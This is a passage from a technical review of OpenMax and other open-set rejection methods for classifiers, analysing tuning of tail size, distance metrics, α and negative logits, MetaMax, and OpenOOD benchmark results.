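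The entropic network gained little from tuning. At η = 100 it already had a correct classification rate of 0.295 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the best setting in the whole search raised its total by only 4%. The softmax network's total varied similarly little on protocol 2, from 1.113 for a setting with η = 10 to 1.170 for the selected one with η = 1,000. Changing the training mattered far more on protocol 1, where the best entropic total exceeds the best softmax total by 0.70. However, the validation images come from the same negative classes that were used to train the entropic network, so this gap overstates its advantage on classes absent from training.

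### Tuning without the unknown classes

Searching for the best tail size η requires images that the system should reject, and these cannot come from the unknown classes. Bendale and Boult use a sample of other unfamiliar images, and Bisgin and colleagues use the negative classes. The tail size is therefore tuned to these substitutes, which may be closer to or farther from the known classes than the real unknowns are.

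In the example class, suppose the negative images lie at distances around 12 and the real unknowns around 20. A limit of 11.3 would reject most of the negatives, along with 25% of the known images. A limit of 15 would reject the real unknowns and only 0.6% of the known images, but the search would never select it. If the negatives were instead around 20 and the real unknowns around 12, the search could select the limit of 15, and the system would accept nearly all the unknown images.

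Protocols 1 and 2 have the milder kind of mismatch. In protocol 1, the negative classes are other four-legged animals, which are closer to dogs than the non-animal unknowns are. In protocol 2, the negatives are other hunting dog breeds, which are closer to the known breeds than the unknown animals are. A setting chosen on similar negatives can still fail on less similar unknowns. For the entropic network on protocol 2, the selected setting reached a false positive rate of 0.1% on test images of negative classes, but no threshold reached that rate on the unknown classes.

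Bisgin and colleagues conclude that OpenMax needs tuning for every new dataset, protocol or application. One could withhold some known classes and use them as substitutes for unknown ones, as Bendale and Boult did to set the distance limit in their earlier Nearest Non-Outlier method. A deep network should be trained without the withheld classes, because otherwise it will have already learned them. The withheld classes may also resemble the remaining ones more than future unknowns will.

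The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit partly share this problem. A user who wants a false positive rate of 1% has to estimate it from substitutes for the unknown classes, and that estimate can be wrong for the same reason. But these scores have only a threshold to set, and a user can choose one that accepts 95% of held-out known images without any examples of unknown classes. The user can also adjust the threshold later without changing the ranking of the inputs, whereas a badly chosen η changes that ranking, and correcting it requires refitting to the stored training distances.

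Wang and colleagues instead treat a plain distance threshold as the harder setting to choose. They compare it with OpenMax and find that the best threshold changes with the number of unknown devices, so no fixed value works well throughout. They present the Weibull fit as a way to avoid setting a threshold by hand. OpenMax does have a natural default, which is to reject an input when "unknown" gets the highest probability, but the position of that boundary still depends on η, which must be chosen earlier. Choosing η instead of a threshold helped somewhat in their experiment, where a sixfold change in η lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

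Searching OpenMax's 96 settings takes little computation because they can all use the same network and training distances. The larger objection is that the search needs suitable images to reject, which the simple scores need only when the user wants to control the false positive rate.

### Setting the tail from the known classes

A user without substitutes for unknown classes can still choose η by deciding how many known images may look like outliers. If at most 2% of a class should have an outlier probability above 0.5, the formula at the start gives an η of 4% of the class. This is like setting a maximum-logit threshold to accept a fixed share of known inputs, and it doesn't show how many unknown inputs the system will accept. *VAEMax* similarly fixes the share at 5% for the larger classes.

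*C²T-OpenMax* (2026), a method for identifying WiFi devices, fits the curve using only training examples for which the network gives the correct class a probability above a set limit. It computes both the class mean and the distances from these examples. Atypical or mislabelled examples are then less likely to stretch the curve. If the removed examples are mainly distant ones, the same η includes more typical examples and moves the boundary inward, so new examples that are difficult but genuine are more likely to be rejected. The probability limit is also another setting to choose.

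A more systematic approach would test whether the fitted curve predicts the distances of new known images. *PRIVET* (2025) does this for a different task, detecting leaked training data from unusually small distances between neighbouring records. It fits Weibull and Gumbel curves to a range of the smallest distances, keeps the better of the two, and checks the result on held-out data. The upper end of the initial range varies from 1% of the sample for photographs of faces to 20% for human genomes, so no single percentage suited every dataset.

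OpenMax could use such a check to select the longest tail for which the curve still matches held-out images of the class. The check would need many images to be precise at the edge. Suppose the curve predicts that 1% of a class lies beyond some distance, and 200 held-out images are available. The expected number beyond that distance is 2, but chance can easily produce anything from 0 to 5, so the check would miss a curve that is wrong by a factor of two. Pooling the held-out images of many classes would make the check more sensitive but would hide errors in individual classes.

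A curve that passes this check may not give the best rejection. The settings Bisgin and colleagues selected would probably fail it, because they include distance multipliers meant to move the curve away from the known images.

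## Distance metric and number of recalibrated classes

OpenMax needs a rule for measuring how far an image lies from a class mean. The Euclidean distance ‖x − μ‖ is the length of the straight line between the image's vector x and the mean μ. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The combined distance adds the two, with a weight b on the Euclidean part:

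d = b‖x − μ‖ + 1 − (x · μ)/(‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

The table gives all three for a class with its mean at (3, 4).

| Point | Euclidean | Cosine | Combined, b = 0.02 | Combined, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 12) | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.054 |

A cosine limit of 0.02 accepts (9, 12), which lies in the same direction as the mean but three times as far from the origin, and rejects (4, 3), which is much closer to the mean. A Euclidean limit of 2 rejects (9, 12) and accepts (4, 3). The point (0.6, 0.8) is a more realistic danger, because unknown images often produce short vectors and cosine distance ignores length. Under the combined distance, (0.6, 0.8) is farther from the mean than (4, 3) when b is 0.02 but closer when b is 0.01, so the weight b is another setting that matters.

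Bendale and Boult object to cosine distance because it leaves the accepted region unbounded. The combined distance avoids this. If it is at most L, the Euclidean distance is at most L/b, so the accepted points lie inside a ball.

Euclidean and cosine distance rank the images in a class differently only because the images' vectors differ in length.

### Two comparisons of metrics

On ImageNet, Bendale and Boult found that the combined distance worked best. Both single metrics were only "marginally" worse, with Euclidean distance very close. They kept η at 20 and α at 10 throughout. As in the tail-size tests, the F-measures can differ by a few hundredths at most, and OpenMax beat softmax with every metric.

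Wang and colleagues found much larger differences with their radio transmitters, using three known and three unknown devices.

| Metric | Accuracy on known devices (%) | Accuracy on unknown devices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean and cosine combined | 93.52 | 93.35 |
| Chebyshev | 93.58 | 89.90 |
| Euclidean | 93.56 | 89.21 |
| Minkowski | 93.56 | 89.21 |
| Canberra | 93.42 | 66.74 |
| Cosine | 93.44 | 44.36 |

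Chebyshev distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Canberra distance divides each difference by the size of the two values, so small coordinates count as much as large ones. Minkowski distance is a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance. The two gave identical results, which suggests that Wang and colleagues ran Euclidean distance twice.

The combination beats Euclidean distance by 4 points on the unknown devices, with no meaningful loss on the known ones. The gain is useful, but it comes from a single table for one group of devices, without repeated runs. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bendale and Boult report the weight b, so nobody can reproduce the combination from the papers alone.

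Cosine distance probably does so badly here because the vectors have so few entries, none of them negative. Wang and colleagues measure distance on a vector with one entry per known device, which makes three entries, and their network sets negative entries to zero. If a signal from an unknown device weakly activates one entry, its vector points in nearly the same direction as the mean of a known class. Vectors with hundreds of entries leave more room for directions to differ, so the 44% result is weak evidence about cosine distance in a large image network.

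### Logits or features

Two experiments that use "OpenMax with cosine distance" can compute that distance on different vectors, because "penultimate layer" can mean two different layers. Bendale and Boult compare vectors of logits, which they call the output of the penultimate layer because they count softmax as the last one. Bisgin and colleagues use the same phrase for the features that the last fully connected layer turns into logits.

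Logit distance reflects only differences that affect the class scores, weighted by how strongly the last layer amplifies them. Feature distance can also reflect an unfamiliar shape or texture that doesn't change the scores, but it picks up harmless variation too. None of these three studies compares the two layers on the same network.

Bisgin and colleagues use only cosine distance, so their version lacks the bounded accepted region that Bendale and Boult used to justify OpenMax. Their results are therefore evidence about recalibrating by angle.

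The layer also doesn't remove a limit that Bendale and Boult acknowledge. They mapped the distances between the 1,000 class means and found that most of OpenMax's misclassifications involve finely divided categories, whose means lie close together. An unknown class that is a slight variant of a known one will probably pass under any of these metrics. So will an adversarial image, which an attacker alters almost invisibly to change its label, if the new label is similar to the true one. OpenMax rejects an image of a hammerhead shark altered to be labeled a scuba diver, but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss one altered to be labeled a great white shark.

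### Why the training distances had to grow

The implementation that Bisgin and colleagues use multiplies each training distance by a factor m before fitting the Weibull curve. It does not multiply test distances, because scaling both would change nothing. If the fitted curve scales with its data, the new curve at distance d equals the old curve at d/m, so every distance limit grows by a factor of m. For example, m = 2 raises a class's cosine distance limit from 0.1 to 0.2, which widens the accepted angle from 26 to 37 degrees.

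These are the values that scored best on validation images, with the selected α beside them.

| | Softmax | Garbage class | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | m = 2.0, α = 10 | m = 1.5, α = 5 | m = 2.0, α = 10 |
| Protocol 2 | m = 2.3, α = 10 | m = 1.7, α = 5 | m = 2.0, α = 3 |
| Protocol 3 | m = 2.3, α = 5 | m = 2.3, α = 2 | m = 2.0, α = 10 |

Bisgin and colleagues suspect that the multiplier is needed because OpenMax fits its curves to the same images that trained the network. Training draws images of a class together, and new images of that class will scatter more widely than the training images. A curve fitted to the training distances would reject too many of them.

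The extreme value machine, an earlier method from Boult's group, needed the opposite correction. It fits a Weibull curve around each training example, using the smallest distances to examples of other classes, and accepts a new image that falls well within the gap between that example and the other classes. Training pushes different classes apart, so these gaps are wider than they will be for new images, and the method accepts too many images unless m is set to shrink them. The best values of m were between 0.2 and 0.7.

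The evidence for that correction is strong. For the softmax network on protocol 1, with a tail of 1,000, the extreme value machine had a summed validation score of 1.507 at m = 0.4 but only 0.628 at m = 1. The lower figure is its accuracy with nothing rejected, because no threshold brought the false positive rate down to 10%, presumably because most unknown images tied with known ones at the highest score.

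For OpenMax the evidence is weaker. The search covered only m = 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, and without a run at m = 1 the published scores do not show how much enlarging the distances helped. The long tails that the search selected may also explain a large m, since the two offset each other.

Bisgin and colleagues propose fitting the curves to validation images in future work, which would also test their explanation. If compact training features are the cause, the best m for a short tail should then drop to about 1.

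### What α changes

Bendale and Boult got their best F-measure at α = 10. Smaller values did worse, and larger ones brought almost no gain. They attribute the lack of gain to the very small logits of the lower-ranked classes. Their graphs show only α = 5 and α = 10, and they describe the results for other values only in the text.

Changing α changes both the number of recalibrated classes and their rank weights. If the weight is (α − i)/α, as printed in the original algorithm, α also limits how far the top logit can fall.

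| α | Top class, printed weight | Top class, corrected weight | Sum of all corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 5.5 |

When α = 2 and the outlier probability is 1, the printed weight moves half of the top class's logit to "unknown". The second class contributes nothing because its weight is 0. "Unknown" can therefore tie with the top class but never beat it, so a poor result at a small α could come from this cap rather than from revising too few classes.

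The corrected weight, (α + 1 − i)/α, removes the cap, but α still controls how large the "unknown" score can get. If the α highest logits all equal z and every outlier probability is 1, the score is z times the sum in the last column. Raising α from 5 to 10 increases it from 3z to 5.5z.

Bisgin and colleagues tried setting α, the number of recalibrated classes, to 2, 3, 5 and 10, and each value was best at least once. The largest, 10, was best for four of the nine networks. In protocol 1 with a tail of 1,000, the same change in α improved one network's score and lowered another's.

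| m | α | Softmax network | Entropic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2 | 1.311 | 2.190 |
| 2.3 | 5 | 1.367 | 2.260 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 1.574 | 2.128 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 1.405 | 2.278 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 1.582 | 1.822 |

At m = 2.0, raising α from 5 to 10 adds 0.177 to the softmax network's score. About three quarters of the gain comes from the term for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which the network could reach only with α = 10. At a false positive rate of 1%, its correct classification rate rises only from 0.261 to 0.287.

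The entropic network loses 0.455 from the same change. Its correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 10% falls from 0.652 to 0.471, although its accuracy with nothing rejected rises slightly. A likely reason for the drop is that a typical photograph of one dog breed lies far from the means of nine other breeds, whose positive logits then add to the score for "unknown".

Yet the best entropic setting in the whole search, at 2.287, also has α = 10, but with a shorter tail of 500. The shorter tail moves the curves outward, so similar breeds lose less of their logits. A good α therefore depends on the tail size and the multiplier, and tuning one of the three with the others fixed can be misleading.

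The number of known classes also matters, because recalibrating ten classes covers 1% of the 1,000 in the 2016 experiment but a third of the 30 in protocol 2. In protocol 2, with a tail of 100 and m = 1.5, raising α from 3 to 10 lowered the correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 1% in all three networks: from 0.107 to 0.079 with softmax training, from 0.152 to 0.111 with the garbage class and from 0.324 to 0.283 with entropic training.

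### Negative logits

With few classes, increasing α soon means recalibrating classes with negative logits, which makes rejection less likely instead of more likely. For example, halving a logit of −4 raises it to −2 and lowers the score for "unknown" by 2.

In this example, a network with six known classes outputs the logits 5, 1, −1, −1, −2 and −2 for an image. The outlier probability is 0.6 for the top class and 1 for the others, and the rank weights are the corrected ones.

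| | α = 2 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised logit of the top class | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Logit of "unknown" | 3.50 | 1.67 |
| Probability of the top class | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Probability of "unknown" | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Decision | reject | accept |

The distances are the same in both columns, but revising four more classes, all far from the image, turns a rejection into an acceptance. With positive logits, a larger α would have strengthened the rejection, so increasing α can have opposite effects in different networks.

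The 2016 experiment may have largely avoided this problem, since the ten highest of 1,000 logits are usually positive. Wang and colleagues avoid it entirely because they apply OpenMax to entries that cannot be negative. Small benchmarks with four or six known classes are the most likely to be affected. One remedy is to revise only the positive logits. Anyone who reports an α close to the number of classes should at least say how the code treats negative logits.

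### MetaMax: recalibration without distances

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) removes the class means and the distances but keeps the Weibull fit. For each class, it takes the training images of that class, pools their logits for all the other classes (the "non-match" logits), and fits a Weibull curve to the q largest. For a test image, it uses the curves to lower the logits of the runner-up classes and assigns the amount removed to "unknown", leaving the top class's logit unchanged.

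They compared this with softmax and OpenMax on three networks and four datasets. These F-measures are for DenseNet, which they used for their main results.

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

MetaMax beat OpenMax in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.024 to 0.066. The softmax figures are not a useful baseline because they appear to involve no rejection. With six of ten digits known, a classifier that labels every known digit correctly but never rejects has a precision of about 0.6 and a recall of 1 for each known class, which gives an F-measure of 0.75. Averaging the six known classes' F-measures with a 0 for "unknown" gives 0.643, almost exactly the reported 0.644.

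MetaMax reached AUROC values of 99.7, 97.7, 93.8 and 84.6 on the four datasets. In the previous comparison of simple scores, the maximum logit was within 2 points of these values on each dataset, but that comparison used different, retrained networks. Lyu and colleagues did not test the maximum logit on their own networks, so their results cannot show that the Weibull step improves on it.

Changing q from 2 to 30 on CIFAR10 kept the F-measure between 0.7109 and 0.7114 and moved the AUROC by about 0.0001. Lyu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it may equally mean that the fitted curve has little influence, since two values can hardly determine the shape of a distribution. With six known classes and 5,000 training images per class, each class has up to 25,000 non-match logits, so even q = 30 uses only the top 0.1%. Most runner-up logits at test time will lie far below that range,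 where the curve is nearly flat and the fixed rank weights largely determine how much each logit is revised. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the number of revised classes, which would have been a more informative test.

The argument for dropping the distances is based on a plot of house-number images showing the digit 4. The distance from the mean of class 4 rises with the logit for 3. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the logit for 3 is one of the coordinates in that distance. The plot also covers only one pair of known classes, so it does not show that runner-up logits can replace distance for unknown images.

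On these small benchmarks, a method can match or beat OpenMax without measuring distance. But the MetaMax algorithm, as printed, can fail in a way that the benchmarks would not reveal. If an image has logits 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the algorithm has nothing to take from the runners-up, so it gives "unknown" a score of 0 and accepts the image with near certainty. Fooling images come close to this pattern because they raise one class score without raising the related ones, and OpenMax's distance measure helped most on these images.

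## Comparisons that run every method on the same network

A published AUROC depends on both the trained network and the scoring rule. Write A(w, s) for the AUROC of rule s on a network with weights w. If two papers test different rules on different networks, the gap between their figures has two parts:

A(w₁, s₁) − A(w₂, s₂) = [A(w₁, s₁) − A(w₂, s₁)] + [A(w₂, s₁) − A(w₂, s₂)]

The gap between two methods' scores can come from how the networks were trained or from the rejection rule. Running both rules on the same weights removes the effect of training, so any remaining gap comes from the rule. Vaze and colleagues did not run OpenMax on their retrained networks, so the effect of the rule remains unknown for the small benchmarks.

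That gap applies to only one network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, changed how the training images for an ImageNet network were distorted and measured the effect on two rules. On unknown classes similar to the known ones, the MSP gained 1.5 points and ASH, which removes a large part of a late layer's activations, gained 4.0. The result of comparing methods on the same network can therefore change when that network is trained better.

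### OpenMax in the OpenOOD benchmark

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 35 methods into one code base and ran them on common datasets. A year later, Zhang and colleagues revised OpenOOD's datasets and repeated most of the training three times. Their known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 200-class subset of ImageNet and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs on each of the first three and used a public 50-layer ResNet for the last.

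For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far unknowns are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near unknowns are the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-selected images. The far unknowns are nature photographs, textures and a sample of Open Images.

The benchmark also includes three distance scores that do not use a Weibull curve: the Mahalanobis score, the nearest-neighbour score and the relative Mahalanobis score. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance computed from a single Gaussian distribution for all the training data.

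The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Dashes mark two omitted values.

| Known classes | Unknowns | OpenMax | MSP | MLS | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.62 ± 0.29 | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 90.64 ± 0.20 |
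| CIFAR-10 | far | 89.62 ± 0.19 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.10 ± 0.89 | 89.72 ± 1.36 | 92.20 ± 0.21 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.41 ± 0.25 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 81.05 ± 0.07 | 58.69 ± 0.09 | 80.15 ± 0.11 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.48 ± 0.41 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | – | 69.39 ± 1.39 | 82.92 ± 0.42 | 82.40 ± 0.17 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 80.27 ± 0.10 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.90 ± 0.04 | 61.93 ± 0.51 | 82.57 ± 0.25 | 81.57 ± 0.17 |
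| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.20 ± 0.17 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 91.11 ± 0.19 | 74.72 ± 0.26 | 88.06 ± 0.34 | 93.16 ± 0.22 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 74.77 | 76.02 | 76.46 | 55.44 | 76.99 | 71.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 89.26 | 85.23 | 89.57 | 74.25 | 86.38 | 90.18 |

In the next table, two scores count as level if they differ by less than the larger of their standard deviations. For ImageNet-1K, which has only one network and therefore no standard deviation, the limit is half a point.

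| OpenMax against | Higher | Level | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-100 far, ImageNet-1K far | ImageNet-200 far | 5 cells |
| MLS | none | CIFAR-10 near, ImageNet-1K far | 5 cells |
| Mahalanobis | 7 cells | CIFAR-10 far | none |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200 far, ImageNet-1K far | none | 6 cells |
| Nearest neighbour | ImageNet-1K near | none | 6 cells |

OpenMax never clearly beats the maximum logit. The maximum logit's result for the far unknowns of CIFAR-100 is missing, but the energy score's result can be used in its place. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it depends mostly on the largest logit, and its results are within 0.6 points of the maximum logit's in the other seven cells. For the far unknowns of CIFAR-100, it reaches 79.77 ± 0.61, level with OpenMax.

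OpenMax is about average among the methods that need no retraining. On ImageNet-1K it ranks 9th of 19 for near unknowns and 11th for far ones. ASH is the best of the 19, scoring 78.2 for near unknowns and 95.7 for far ones, but it does poorly on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that no method is best on every dataset.

### Near unknowns, far unknowns and the role of the logits

Averaged over the four sets of known classes, OpenMax scores 2.1 points lower than the MSP on near unknowns and 1.2 points higher on far ones. Bendale and Boult had expected OpenMax to struggle with unknown classes that resemble known ones.

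Most of OpenMax's lead on far unknowns comes from ImageNet-1K, where it beats the MSP by 4.0 points. The maximum logit, which uses no distances, beats the MSP by 4.3 points there. On the far unknowns of CIFAR-100, OpenMax beats the MSP by 1.7 points and the energy score beats it by 2.0. So in both cases where OpenMax clearly beats the MSP, a score computed from the logits alone does at least as well. The extra "unknown" term in OpenMax's softmax could explain the whole gain.

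The loss on near unknowns probably comes from the distances, because other methods that use distances show a similar pattern. VIM, for example, combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie from the main directions of the training features.

| Change from the MSP, in points | OpenMax | VIM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | −3.9 | −5.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100, far | +1.7 | +3.9 | +4.6 |
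| ImageNet-200, near | −3.1 | −4.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | +0.1 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | −1.3 | −3.9 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | +4.0 | +7.5 | +5.0 |

All three methods lose on near unknowns and gain on far ones. OpenMax therefore shares the usual weakness of distance methods, but it gains less than the other two in most of the comparisons on far unknowns. CIFAR-10, which has only ten known classes, is an exception. There, the nearest-neighbour score beats the MSP by 2.6 points even on near unknowns, while OpenMax trails the MSP slightly, so that network contains useful distance information that OpenMax does not use.

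OpenMax's true deficit in the ImageNet results for near unknowns may be larger than the table shows. The hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark make up half of the average, and they reportedly overlap with the known classes, which would shrink the gaps between methods.

The label "near" also means something different for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found its 1,000 classes too varied to sort unknown images by meaning, so they called a dataset near if it was hard for detectors. The first edition put the nature photographs and the Open Images sample with the near unknowns, and the second moved both to the far group.

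### Distances without a Weibull fit

OpenMax beats the plain Mahalanobis score by 18 to 19 points on near unknowns for every dataset except CIFAR-10. Most of this advantage comes from the logits OpenMax starts from rather than from the Weibull curve, since the maximum logit alone beats the same score by 21 to 22 points.

Changing how the Mahalanobis score measures distance has an equally large effect. Subtracting the background distance raises the AUROC on near unknowns by 21 points for each of those three datasets. For example, a photograph of a known class with unusual lighting might lie at distance 50 from its class and 48 from the background, while an unknown object lies at 40 and 30. The plain distance ranks the known photograph as more unusual. Subtracting gives relative distances of 2 and 10, which rank the two correctly. A Weibull curve for each class can't make this correction, because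 it only rescales the distance to that class and doesn't account for how unusual the image is in general.

SHE is more similar to OpenMax. It stores one template per class and scores an image by comparing its representation with the template, much as OpenMax compares an image with a class mean.

| AUROC (%) | OpenMax | SHE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.6 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 76.4 | 79.0 |
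| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 89.3 | 90.9 |

OpenMax is much better on CIFAR-10, but the other six results show no consistent advantage. The two methods also differ in how they use the logits, so even the large gap on CIFAR-10 does not show that the tail fit helps. OpenOOD does not test OpenMax with a fixed curve in place of the fitted one, which would isolate the effect of the fit.

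Zhang and colleagues tested how detectors handle known objects that look unusual by adding blurred, stylised and newly collected images of the known classes, which a good detector should accept. On ImageNet-1K, the MSP fell from 76.0 to 60.8 on near unknowns and from 85.2 to 72.3 on far ones. SHE, the template method, fell less in both cases, from 73.8 to 61.2 and from 90.9 to 83.0. These results don't support the concern that distances are especially fragile for such images, which may lie far from others of their class. The concern may still apply to OpenMax, whose curves rise steeply near the edge of a class.

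### How much the implementation can matter

The 2022 edition covers a wider range of tasks. Four of them split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, as in the small benchmarks described earlier. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, which they list as a weakness. In table cells with two figures, the first is for near unknowns and the second is for far unknowns.

| AUROC (%), 2022 edition | OpenMax | MSP | MLS | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
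|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 known and 4 unknown | 97.3 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 89.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 42.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 and 50 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 55.1 | 83.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 and 180 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 57.6 | 74.1 |
| MNIST against other datasets | 94.2 / 98.9 | 91.5 / 98.5 | 92.5 / 99.1 | 98.0 / 98.1 | 96.5 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 against other datasets | 85.8 / 86.2 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 86.1 / 88.8 | 66.5 / 88.8 | 90.5 / 92.8 |
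| CIFAR-100 against other datasets | 73.1 / 63.1 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 81.0 / 78.6 | 51.4 / 70.1 | 79.9 / 82.2 |
| ImageNet against other datasets | 66.0 / 84.9 | 69.3 / 86.2 | 73.6 / 92.3 | 68.3 / 94.0 | 80.8 / 98.0 |

OpenMax beats the MSP in all three MNIST comparisons and loses to it in the other nine. It beats the maximum logit only once, by 1.7 points, when a digit classifier has to reject letters and clothing. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances both do better than OpenMax in that test.

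OpenMax scored 3.3 points lower than the MSP on near ImageNet unknowns, although the comparison should have favoured OpenMax. According to Zhang and colleagues, the makers of ImageNet-O, one of the datasets used, selected images that fool the MSP on a 50-layer ResNet.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to trust. Between the two editions, OpenMax rose from 63.1 to 79.5 on far unknowns, while the MSP moved only from 77.6 to 77.8. The second edition replaced one of the four far datasets, but a replacement that affected OpenMax this much would probably have affected the MSP too. The later code also fixed some bugs, and the energy score, which should closely track the maximum logit, rose from 68.0 to 79.8. An error or a poor setting is therefore a likely cause of OpenMax's low score in the first edition, and the second edition is the better guide to its performance.

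The first edition also gives OpenMax an accuracy of 56.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.1% for the MSP, MLS and nearest neighbour. If a rejected known image counts as an error, OpenMax rejected or relabelled at least 27% of the known images that the network had classified correctly. The second edition gives OpenMax the same 77.25% as every other method that needs no retraining. This is presumably the network's own accuracy, so the newer figures do not show how often OpenMax changes a correct answer.

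Fitting and testing on CIFAR-100 took 473 seconds for OpenMax, 85 for the nearest-neighbour score, 57 for the maximum logit and 1,113 for the plain Mahalanobis score.

### Could better settings rescue OpenMax?

The benchmark may have tested OpenMax with poor settings. Neither edition gives the tail size, α or distance metric used. Yang and colleagues tried five common values for each setting that needed tuning and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images. In the project's code, OpenOOD (2022), this search is off by default, and neither paper reports whether the search covered OpenMax. If it tuned the nearest-neighbour score and left OpenMax at fixed values, the comparison would be uneven.

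Another library, pytorch-ood, by default fits 25 distances, recalibrates ten classes (α = 10) and gives the Euclidean part of the distance a weight of 1. The cosine part is at most 2, and Euclidean distances between logit vectors are often much larger, so the combined distance is close to plain Euclidean distance. A tail of 25 covers at most 0.5% of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class and at least 5% of the 500 in a CIFAR-100 class. With ten known classes, an α of 10 recalibrates all of them, including those with negative logits, which can weaken a rejection. No single set of defaults is likely to suit all four OpenOOD datasets.

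The objection about tuning is therefore reasonable, but tuning would have to account for gaps of different sizes. OpenMax trails the maximum logit by 1.7 points of AUROC on the near unknowns of ImageNet-1K, by 2.6 on ImageNet-200 and by 4.6 on CIFAR-100. In Neal and colleagues' experiments, OpenMax barely beat softmax even with its best tail size. They tuned no other setting and used small, weakly trained networks, but nothing in their results suggests that tuning would raise AUROC by four or five points.

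A search would also favour settings that suit whichever unknowns the validation set contains. For the CIFAR tests, OpenOOD's validation unknowns are TinyImageNet classes, which resemble the near unknowns, while for the ImageNet tests they come from Open Images, which belongs to the far group. Tuning on ImageNet would therefore favour settings that catch far unknowns, on which OpenMax already matches the maximum logit, and could worsen its results on near unknowns.

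Bisgin and colleagues selected settings well outside these defaults and ran the competing scores on the same networks, so their experiment is a better test than OpenOOD of how well OpenMax can perform.

OpenOOD's results for OpenMax come from ResNets, and the ranking of methods changes with the type of network. Zhang and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis score works much better on transformers than on ResNets, while ASH works much worse. They also tested two networks trained on very large image collections, CLIP and DINOv2, but only with the MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP can classify images using only the class names, and OpenMax cannot work in that mode because there are no correctly classified training images from which to compute a mean. DINOv2 does not have this problem, since Zhang and colleagues trained a last layer on its features with ImageNet labels. DINOv2 outperformed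 an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every test, so OpenMax would be worth testing again on its features.

### Acoustic scenes

In *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020) compared three rejection methods on sound recordings rather than images. They trained a small network to recognise ten kinds of place from ten-second recordings, then applied a softmax threshold, OpenMax and an autoencoder to it. The autoencoder is a second network that tries to reconstruct the recording given the predicted class, and a large reconstruction error counts as a sign of an unknown scene.

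| Method | Known scenes correct (%) | Unknown scenes rejected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold 0.5 | 63.8 | 35.9 | 68.7 |
| Softmax, threshold 0.6 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 68.7 |
| Softmax, threshold 0.7 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 68.7 |
| OpenMax | 46.7 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| Autoencoder | 60.2 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

OpenMax has a higher AUROC than softmax thresholding, but a softmax threshold of 0.7 rejects 15 percentage points more of the unknown scenes at nearly the same accuracy on known scenes. Interpolating between the softmax results at 0.6 and 0.7 to match OpenMax's accuracy on known scenes exactly leaves a gap of about 13 points.

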